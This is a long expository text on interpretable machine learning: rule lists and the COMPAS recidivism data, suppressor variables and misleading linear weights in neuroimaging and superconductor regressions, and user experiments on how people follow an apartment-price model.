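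The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are 1.8 million ways to arrange three of them in order and about 25 billion ways to arrange five. CORELS avoids checking most of these with a technique called branch and bound. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. The program then considers lists that open with a different pair of rules, and that pair misclassifies 35% of all defendants. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, since a defendant leaves the list at the first rule that fits. Every list with that opening must therefore total at least 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36, so the program can discard them all without examining them.

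When several openings contain the same conditions in a different order, the program also keeps only the best. Another shortcut looks for defendants whose features are identical but whose outcomes differ. If 22 of 40 defendants with identical features reoffended, any model must get at least 18 of the 40 wrong, because it gives them all the same prediction. This shortcut mattered most on the Florida data. CORELS typically found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to rule out every alternative, but without this shortcut it ran for more than two hours and used up its memory before finishing.

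The proof shows only that no other list built from those 122 conditions has a lower total on the training data at that penalty per rule. Other lists may be nearly as good, and some may do better on new defendants. Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten overlapping parts of the data, using slightly different age groups. The best list had three rules in seven cases. In the other three, it had a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25.

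### How accurate the list is

Dressel and Farid (2018) made a similar comparison in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They asked 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and trained a logistic regression on only age and number of previous convictions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports the participants' average accuracy as 62%, and Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports 67% accuracy for the regression. The COMPAS and CORELS figures in the table come from Angelino and colleagues, who counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending.

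| Predictor | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "No new arrest" for everyone | None | 54% |
| Untrained people | Short description | 62% |
| COMPAS | Questionnaire and criminal record | 66.0% |
| CORELS rule list | Age, sex, priors | 66.5% |
| Dressel and Farid's regression | Age, priors | 67% |

The last three rows are effectively tied. The accuracy of the CORELS lists had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across test groups, and Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference between CORELS, COMPAS and methods such as random forests.

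equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their regression on the same sample, which would flatter it. That objection does not apply to CORELS, since Angelino and colleagues tested each list on people left out of its training. When they allowed only age and priors, they got the same two-rule list all ten times, with accuracy again comparable to that of COMPAS. The company also asked for tests on outside data, and here it has a point, because all these figures come from one county. It took the tie as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. But a tie with two rules is weak support for a questionnaire of 137 items, even if, as the company says, most of those items serve to assess defendants' needs and the risk model has only six inputs.

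The data also have problems. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years, which makes reoffending look more common than it was. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticize researchers for often using the dataset as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

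### Trees and point scores

A rule list is a decision tree with a particular shape. Each rule settles one group of cases and passes the rest along, whereas other trees can split every group again. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that rule lists can still be more compact. If each rule may combine up to three conditions, a list can express everything that a tree three levels deep can, and more. Both can be larger than they need to be, and Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* warns that greedy methods may produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

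Scoring systems are linear models whose weights are small whole numbers, so a person can add up the points by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when one such system gave parolees points for being a "ne'er do well". Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression to whole numbers often works badly. For example, three weights of 0.4 each round to zero, although together they are worth more than a point. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fit the data well, and penalizes each feature used. With ten features, there are about 17 trillion possible combinations of weights. Rudin shows a RiskSLIM model that predicts arrest within three years from five items, each worth one point or minus one.

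Readable models can differ in quality. For searches of people stopped by New York police, an earlier team had reduced a regression with 7,705 variables to three variables, scored as 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity. If officers searched only people with two or more points, they would find less than a quarter of the weapons in the data. With the rule lists that CORELS found, they would find at least 40% while searching well under a quarter of the people stopped.

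### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses COMPAS as the main example in a general argument. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. For many high-stakes problems, an equally accurate readable model exists, so Rudin argues that organisations should use it instead of trying to explain a black box. Rudin suggests a law against deploying a black box where a readable model performs equally well or, failing that, a duty to report how well readable models perform.

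The claim about perfect explanations is strongest for a simple model that imitates a black box as a whole. If the simple model agrees with the black box on 90% of defendants, it gets the black box's prediction wrong for the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group they are in. Even when the predictions agree, the two models may use different information, because a rule based on race could reproduce most predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

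But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who knows this has true and useful information about the score, even without the whole formula. A complicated model can also have a short, exact explanation. If a large neural network happened to learn the four-line rule list above, the four lines would describe its predictions perfectly. Rudin would then keep the four lines and discard the network, which seems right. But the explanation would still be exact, so the premise rules out less than "explanations must be wrong" suggests.

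COMPAS also fits this premise poorly. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely secret, and puts COMPAS in the second group. Its owner could solve the problem by publishing the formula.

The claim that readable models are as accurate as black boxes is empirical. It holds for the Florida data and held for the pneumonia data in 2015. Rudin found that algorithms for predicting failures in New York's electrical grid differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy much more. Rudin limits the claim mainly to data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, and as of 2019 had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

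The claim has weakened for tabular data in general, because pretrained networks such as TabPFN now outperform additive models. These networks also predict loan defaults well, and credit scoring was one of the areas where Rudin hoped a ban on unnecessary black boxes might apply. Results on other datasets do not show whether the networks would also do better at predicting re-arrest, where much of the error comes from the outcomes themselves.

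### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

When outcomes are noisy, many different models end up close to the best achievable accuracy. Suppose that every defendant has either a 60% or a 40% chance of a new arrest, depending on their features. The best possible model would predict "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, and would be right 60% of the time. A cruder model that puts a fifth of each group in the wrong group would be right 56% of the time, only 4 points less. If the chances were instead 95% and 5%, the best model would be right 95% of the time and the cruder one 77%, a gap of 18 points.

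In other words, the Rashomon set (every model in some class whose error is within a small amount ε of the lowest) is large. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. If simple models are spread densely enough through the space of complicated ones, a large set of good models is likely to include at least one of them. The set is usually too hard to measure directly, but they suggest treating similar accuracy across very different algorithms, as seen in the Florida data, as a sign that it is large.

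In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a second effect of noise. Flexible models tend to memorise noise and then do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, where a larger share of the models tends to perform almost as well as the best one.

Neither argument guarantees that a good simple model exists, and both have limited relevance to problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in clear photographs. The amount of noise also depends on the information the model is given. Two defendants with the same age and record may look identical in the Florida data but differ in ways that better records would reveal. The COMPAS questionnaire allowed a test of this because it also asks about work, drugs and family, but the extra questions did not make COMPAS more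 accurate.

### Replies to Rudin

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can say that an approximation is often good enough, and Rudin partly agrees. A neural network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain type of machine, and Rudin writes that even an explanation method would have exposed this. An explanation doesn't have to be as accurate to help find a suspected fault as it does to justify a particular prison sentence. Rudin would also accept many approximations if they were called something else, such as "summaries of predictions". ProPublica's regression is a reasonable summary of who received high scores in Broward County, but people misread it as an account of how COMPAS computes those scores.

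Another reply is that some data have no simple features. A rule about one pixel in an X-ray means nothing to a doctor, and CORELS needs conditions that a person can put into words. Rudin answers that designers can make parts of an image model readable without losing accuracy. This claim concerns a different kind of model, so the success of rule lists on criminal records does little to support it.

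Companies also argue that people would game a public formula. Rudin replies that a good score should reward only real improvement, so that a person who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. Many scores don't meet that standard. For example, people can raise their credit score by asking for a higher credit limit, which doesn't make them better borrowers. But people can do little to game the Florida rule list, because they can't change their age or their past arrests.

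Secrecy also harms defendants. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone had entered incorrect information in his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had affected his score, because he did not know the formula. With the rule list, he could have checked in seconds. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff get 1% of answers wrong, 73% of forms with 130 questions will contain at least one mistake. The violence score uses at most 26 of those questions, by Rudin and colleagues' later count, but 23% of defendants would still have an error in at least one of the 26.

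A readable rule can still be unfair. Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS had nearly the same pattern of errors as COMPAS, with more false alarms for black defendants and more missed reoffenders among white ones. They suggest that this is because the rules use age and criminal history, and black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Because the rules are readable, someone who thinks that recorded crimes partly reflect where police patrol can object to the third rule specifically. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the list in practice, and say that no decision should rest on age and criminal history alone.

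### Equal accuracy, different reasons

The two-feature list that CORELS found predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It is about as accurate as the longer list, which also uses sex. For a 19-year-old man with no priors, the longer list predicts a new arrest because he is young and male, while the shorter one predicts no new arrest. For a 19-year-old woman with three priors, the shorter list predicts a new arrest and the longer one does not. Each list explains its own predictions exactly, but the data give little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

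Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Fisher and others, who considered all models of a certain kind that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that rely most and least on race. This gives a range for the reliance on race, whereas ProPublica's regression gave a single weight. If that range runs from almost nothing to a great deal, nobody can tell from the scores alone how much COMPAS uses race. Later algorithms can list every sparse decision tree in the Rashomon set, so an analyst can check whether a feature matters in all of the good trees or only in some.

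A large Rashomon set also gives the model's builder a choice. A court that objects to using sex can pick the list without it and lose almost no accuracy. Race is harder to remove. Angelino and colleagues offered CORELS conditions that included race, and none of the best lists used those conditions. But CORELS penalizes every rule, so it will leave out a feature whose information is mostly available from age and priors, much as the additive model in the previous section gave race a flat curve. Although the list computes its predictions without using race, the difference in false alarms remains.

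## Brain recordings and superconductors: when linear weights mislead

Neuroscientists often train linear models, known as decoders, on brain recordings to predict what a person is doing or perceiving, such as whether they are imagining moving their left or right hand. The features come from channels, such as electrodes on the scalp or small blocks of tissue in a scanner image. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two uses for these models. A paralysed patient who communicates through a decoder needs it to be accurate. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain produce the activity, and might look for the channels with the largest weights. But a decoder can put large weights on channels that carry no signal of interest and small weights on channels that do, so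 a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut the tissue that matters.

### A weight that cancels noise

Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second electrode picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best linear decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, which leaves exactly s. Its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although the second electrode records nothing about the brain signal. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable. If the second electrode records only a tenth of the disturbance, its weight has to be −10, ten times the size of the first electrode's weight.

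A suppressor's weight can also be positive. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding twice the second channel to the first cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation between the decoder's output and the true condition rises from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92 with both. The best possible decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though only the first channel's average differs between conditions.

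Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general rule for two features of this kind (XAI is short for explainable AI). The suppressor's weight, divided by the weight of the informative feature, is

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If the noise is uncorrelated, the suppressor gets no weight. In the example above, c is −0.77 and the noise in the first channel is 2.6 times as large, which gives the ratio of 2.

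A weight can thus pick up signal, cancel noise or do some of each, and a reader cannot tell which from the number.

### Age as a suppressor

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may be linked to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that the risk of disease depends on how far the patient is above normal. The best model is then

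score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A 40-year-old with a pressure of 140 scores 20, and an 80-year-old with the same pressure scores 0. A reader might conclude from the negative weight that old age protects against the disease, although the disease is equally common at every age.

If a clerk changes only the age on the form, from 40 to 50, the score falls by 5, as the weight predicts. But if the patient actually gets ten years older, their normal pressure also rises by 5, and the score stays the same.

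The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a link between sex and work performance in its training data, or it may be correcting another feature, such as a test score, for a sex difference that has nothing to do with performance.

### Activation patterns

To find the channels that carry a signal, the neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues reverses the direction of the model. A decoder is a backward model, because it computes the signal from the channels. A forward model describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel, and its numbers form the activation pattern. For a decoder with one output, the pattern is

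a = Σw / (variance of the output)

Here w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together. In the electrode example, let s and d be independent, each with a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share d. Multiplying the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 1]] by the weights (1, −1) gives

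first electrode: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
second electrode: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The output is s, whose variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). This shows that only the first electrode picks up the signal.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. Haufe and colleagues note that, for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, it also equals the covariance between the feature and the true outcome. The surgeon could therefore get the same pattern, apart from its scale, by comparing each channel with the outcome separately, without training a decoder. That suits a question about the brain, but it means the pattern contains little information about how the decoder works.

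The 2026 paper by Haufe and colleagues turns the idea into a general requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a clearly nonzero importance is statistically associated with the outcome. Weights lack this property, as do LIME, common versions of SHAP and most other popular post-hoc methods. This is unsurprising on a linear model, since the post-hoc methods largely reproduce the weights.

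Post-hoc methods can use the same correction. LIME and similar methods fit a small linear model around one input. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) convert that model's weights into an activation pattern for the neighbourhood of the input. They tested this on an artificial problem with three features, the third of which was pure disturbance. LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave the third feature substantial importance, but the corrected method gave it almost none.

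### Eighty-one features of superconductors

In the electrode example, the best weights are known exactly and still mislead. Strong correlation between features causes another problem, because the data may barely determine the weights. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, using data on 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. A linear model predicts that temperature from 81 features: the number of elements in the material, and ten statistics (such as the mean, geometric mean and range) for each of eight properties of those elements (such as atomic mass and radius). Many of these features are nearly duplicates.

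Sharma and colleagues drew 500 random samples of 810 materials each, or ten materials per feature, and fitted the model to each sample. The standard deviations of the weights across samples were comparable to the average weights or larger. A physicist with a single sample of that size could easily have reported the wrong sign for a weight.

The weights stabilized with samples of 16,200 materials. The model explained about 74% of the variance in critical temperature on both training and test data, so it was not overfitting. But the weights still made little physical sense. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with critical temperature in the same direction, yet their weights have opposite signs.

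### Why similar features get opposite weights

Suppose all features and the outcome have been rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The least-squares weights are then

w = C⁻¹R

where C is the table of correlations between features, and R lists each feature's correlation with the outcome. The table can be broken down into eigenvectors, which are combinations of the features that are uncorrelated with one another. The eigenvalue λ of each combination is its variance. In these terms the formula becomes

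w = Σₖ (1/λₖ) (uₖ · R) uₖ

where uₖ is the k-th eigenvector and the sum runs over all of them. Dividing by λ means that a combination which hardly varies in the data gets multiplied by a large number. The smallest eigenvalue in the superconductor data is about 0.00005, so its multiplier is about 20,000.

Two features are enough to see the effect. If their correlation is 0.99, the eigenvectors are their sum and their difference (each divided by √2), with eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. If the features' correlations with the outcome are 0.60 and 0.59, the weights are

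w₁ = (0.60 + 0.59) / (2 × 1.99) + (0.60 − 0.59) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80
w₂ = (0.60 + 0.59) / (2 × 1.99) − (0.60 − 0.59) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

The two features are almost identical and predict the outcome almost equally well, but one has a large positive weight and the other a negative one. The difference between similar features has a small variance, so it gets a large multiplier, which pushes the two weights in opposite directions. If a new sample gave correlations of 0.59 and 0.60, the weights would swap. With about a hundred cases, chance alone easily produces a change of that size.

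The same eigenvalues determine how much a weight varies between samples. For given values of the features, the variance of the weight on feature f is

Var(w_f) = (σ² / N) × (C⁻¹)_ff, with (C⁻¹)_ff = Σₖ (u_fk)² / λₖ = 1 / (1 − R_f²)

Here N is the number of cases, σ² is the variance of the outcome that the features leave unexplained, u_fk is the entry for feature f in the k-th eigenvector, and R_f² is the share of feature f's variance that the other features can predict. Statisticians call 1 / (1 − R_f²) the variance inflation factor and, as a rule of thumb, treat values above 10 as severe. In the two-feature example it is 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50, which makes the typical error in each weight seven times as large as for uncorrelated features. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of atomic radius has a variance inflation factor of about 10,000 and one of the largest weights in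 the model.

A larger sample shrinks σ² / N but doesn't change the multipliers 1/λ in the weights. If the true correlations are 0.60 and 0.59, the weights stay at 0.80 and −0.20 however much data there is. Such opposite weights may even be useful. For example, the geometric mean of the atomic masses equals the ordinary mean when all the elements weigh the same, and falls further below it as the masses spread out. A model can use this spread to predict the critical temperature by giving the two means opposite weights, which then make sense only when interpreted together.

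A linear model can predict accurately and still have misleading weights, because shifting the weights along a combination of features with little variance hardly changes the error. In the two-feature example, the best weights explain 36.1% of the variance in the outcome, and equal weights of 0.30 on both features would explain 35.6%.

### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression, a common treatment for correlated features, penalises large weights during training. This replaces each multiplier 1/λ with 1/(λ + α), where α is the penalty strength. With α = 0.1, the multiplier for the difference in our example falls from 100 to about 9, while the multiplier for the sum barely changes.

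| α | First weight | Second weight | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.80 | −0.20 | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 36.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 35.6% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 31.6% |

Sharma and colleagues found the same with the superconductor data. A penalty of 0.1 kept the predictions good, made the weights much more stable between samples of 810 materials and removed most of the alternating signs. They also proved that, for penalties α in the practical range, the variance inflation factor under ridge regression is at most 1/(4α), so a penalty of 0.025 keeps it to 10 or less. Results for data on wine quality, household energy use and online news followed a similar curve.

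But ridge regression does not settle which weights a physicist should believe. In the table, accuracy drops by only half a percentage point between the first row and the third, while the second feature's weight goes from negative to nearly as large as the first feature's. Choosing α for the best predictions therefore rules out almost none of this range, and Sharma and colleagues see no fundamental reason to prefer one value for interpretation. As α grows, the weights become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the outcome, which for a least-squares model is also its activation pattern. A strong penalty makes the weights look sensible by ignoring how the features relate to one another, and eventually the predictions become less accurate.

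Ridge regression also does little about suppressors. If we rescale the two electrodes to equal variance, the decoder's weights are 1.41 and −1.00. A penalty of 0.1 changes them to 1.10 and −0.70, so the second electrode still looks important. Its variance inflation factor is only 2, so a researcher using the rule of thumb would see no cause for concern.

Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer features. In *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2026), they tested this on a simulated liquid close to turning into glass, using 276 features of each particle's surroundings to predict how far it would move. Ridge regression stabilised the weights but left too many to interpret. They got models that were both fairly accurate and readable only after reducing the number of features. These models linked movement to how tightly particles are packed and how the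 mixture varies locally. But as with the pneumonia model, removing a feature lets correlated ones take over its effect, so the features that remain may be stand-ins for others.

### Additive and sparse models

Haufe and colleagues argue that every kind of model usually called interpretable shares this limit with post-hoc methods, including linear models, additive models, decision trees and models with few nonzero weights. People read such models as if the features were independent. If they were, weights of 1 and −1 would mean that the outcome tends to be lower when x₂ is high. In the electrode data, the model has the same weights, but x₂ has no relation to the outcome. Nobody can tell these two situations apart by inspecting the model, however simple it is.

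Haufe and colleagues concede that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate. But a penalty on the number of features will not remove a suppressor that improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for including it.

In an additive model, a suppressor has a curve instead of a weight. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended activation patterns to these curves with a method called PatternGAM. It computes the covariance between a curve's values and the model's total score (before conversion to a probability) over all cases, then divides by the variance of the total score. In the electrode example, the second electrode's curve is the line −x₂, and its covariance with the total score, s, is zero. Because this ratio depends on the curve's scale, PatternGAM also fits a logistic regression with that curve as its only input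 and multiplies the curve by the resulting weight, which flattens the curve of a pure suppressor.

Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to a model that predicted patient deaths from hospital records. They found one feature that the model used although it was uninformative about death. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted death by itself, but the full model did not use it. A doctor who saw only the original curves would have thought the first feature was related to death, misread the direction of the second and overlooked the third. But PatternGAM only stretches, flattens or flips each curve, so it cannot correct a curve that has the wrong shape. Zhang and colleagues showed that correlated features can produce such curves.

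### What the weight does explain

A defender of linear models can reply that the weight of −1 describes the calculation exactly, because the decoder does subtract the second reading. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) criticize reading weights directly, but they draw a distinction that supports this reply in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They separate the features that influence a model, which for a linear model are those with nonzero weights, from the features that are statistically related to the outcome. Both electrodes influence the decoder, but only x₁ is statistically related to the outcome. They propose to call a feature important only if it has that statistical relation. Someone who wants to know how the model works has good reason to define importance by influence on the model instead.

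On that question the defender is right, and the activation pattern is misleading. An engineer who took (1, 0) for a description of the decoder might conclude that the second electrode was unnecessary and unplug it. The output would then be s + d, with a disturbance as large as the signal. The decoder does use the second reading, because its output changes if that reading changes while the first stays the same. Haufe and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such examples cast doubt on the notion of a model "using a feature".

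The critics are right when the question is how the world works. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make the general argument. Researchers can check that a model's predictions match what happens and that an explanation matches the model, but neither check shows that the model reaches its answers in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin are concerned with models too complex to read, and argue that this would hold even if both checks came out perfect. The electrode decoder passes both checks perfectly, since its predictions are exactly right and its weights are visible, yet a surgeon who inferred that the tissue under the second electrode produces the signal would be wrong. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses if researchers also have evidence from outside the model.

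Activation patterns show only statistical associations, which need not be causal. In the pneumonia data, asthma was associated with fewer deaths, so an activation pattern would also have made it look as if asthma lowered risk.

Activation patterns can be further from the causes than weights are. In Lipton's flu example, suppose that vaccinated people still catch flu more often than others because they are more often at high risk. An activation pattern would then link vaccination to more flu. A model that also includes old age and weak immunity could give vaccination a negative weight, which is closer to the vaccine's real effect.

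### When weights can support claims about the world

Comparing weights requires common units. If a researcher records atomic radius in nanometres instead of picometres, its weight becomes a thousand times larger but the predictions stay the same. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as Sharma and colleagues did, solves this for a given dataset, but the same physical effect would have a different weight in a dataset with a wider range of materials.

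The features should also be only weakly dependent on one another. If they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the covariance matrix multiplies every weight by the same amount, so the activation pattern is proportional to the weights and the two readings agree. According to the neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, real brain data hardly ever meet this condition. The variance inflation factor detects near-duplicates but can miss suppressors, so it helps to compare the sign of each weight with the sign of the feature's own correlation with the outcome. If the signs differ, the weight depends on the other features in the model, and a reader should find out why before drawing conclusions from it.

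Refitting the model on resampled data shows which weights are stable. Varying the ridge penalty is also useful, since a weight whose sign changes between α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 is a poor basis for a claim about physics. Stability is necessary for such a claim but not enough, because the superconductor weights with opposite signs were stable in the large samples.

Finally, the reader needs to know how the data arose. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who measures blood glucose to test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast despite being told not to. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the reading, and diabetes adds 40. Healthy patients average 109 after eating 60 grams and 149 after eating 160 grams, which is also the average for diabetics who ate 60 grams. A model that receives both numbers should therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes,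 because the breakfast already accounts for the high reading. The doctor knows this, and so doesn't conclude that large breakfasts prevent or treat diabetes.

Examining each feature separately would also show no link between breakfast and diabetes, but it can miss features that matter only together. For example, if two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe instead propose a version of SHAP that takes a diagram of causes as an additional input. If the diagram shows that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose but not each other, this version assigns breakfast no importance. The diagram has to come from medical knowledge or experiments, because observations alone generally do not determine what causes what.

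## Apartment prices: what people do with weights they can see

A weight that describes a model's arithmetic exactly helps a person only if they can read and use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 participants. They pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

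The participants, recruited on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Most had the help of a linear model, which in its smaller version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A larger version added six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers kept the first two weights and the constant the same, and chose apartments that both versions priced the same to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was displayed.

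### Predicting the model and following it

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, each person with a model went through twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments, from the version of the paper published in 2021:

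| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
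| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing two weights made people much better at predicting the model's output, but people who saw eight did worse than the groups who saw no weights. Even with two weights, the average guess was off by $132,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. Two multiplications would have given the model's prediction almost exactly, so many people evidently skipped the arithmetic.

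The researchers expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones. They found no significant difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's ($155,000 against $151,000). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so any benefit is probably small. People would have made better estimates by following the model more, because its average error on these apartments was about $180,000, lower than that of any group who used it. Having a model improved people's estimates by about $90,000, but showing them how it worked did not measurably improve them further.

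People who saw two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical American ones. The other main results appeared again.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom works for ordinary apartments, where more bathrooms usually come with more bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the two-feature model prices at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000. The other two bathrooms therefore add $700,000, which is more than any buyer is likely to pay for them.

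The researchers expected visible weights to help people catch this mistake, but the weights had the opposite effect. The model's displayed prediction was $1.5 million. People who saw the weights estimated about $1.43 million on average, while those who did not went lower, to about $1.31 million. The pattern was the same in the second experiment.

Results were less clear for the other test case, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which both versions of the model overpriced by different amounts. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but the estimates of people who saw the weights were further from the actual price.

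"Catching a mistake" here means only giving an estimate well away from the model's. Someone could do that without understanding what had gone wrong.

### Distraction or persuasion

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the displayed numbers distracted people from noticing the odd combination of rooms. They also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. When participants estimated a price, their earlier guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who saw two weights had guessed that prediction well, but it was too high for this apartment. People without the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

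The third experiment changed the order, so that its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model and then revised their estimates. This time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Perhaps they had already noticed the bathrooms when they priced the apartments without a model. Visible weights also made no significant difference to how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half the distance.

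The fourth experiment tested the distraction account directly on 800 people. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the step of guessing its prediction. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. There were two trap apartments, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The average estimates were:

| Apartment | Model | Weights shown | Weights hidden | Weights shown, with message | Weights hidden, with message |
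|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

The message lowered estimates in both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Without the message, visible weights did harm even though nobody had made a guess to anchor on, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

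The results fit the distraction account but don't establish it, because the researchers did not measure what people paid attention to. The display also contained only two weights and a constant, which seems too little to overwhelm people. Alternatively, the weights may have persuaded people. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept a price of $1.5 million.

The researchers found some support for this in a small trial they ran while planning the third experiment. People who had seen the two weights made first estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. They had probably adopted the model's price per bathroom as their own. A message about bathrooms would counteract both persuasion and distraction, so the fourth experiment cannot separate the two.

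### How many features a person can use

The apartment experiments compared two features with eight. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested smaller differences in complexity. They asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, with the help of either a linear model's weights or a decision tree. Both the linear model and the tree imitated the network and agreed with it on 90% of the cases. Using six weights instead of three, or a tree with three levels instead of two, made no significant difference to people's performance.

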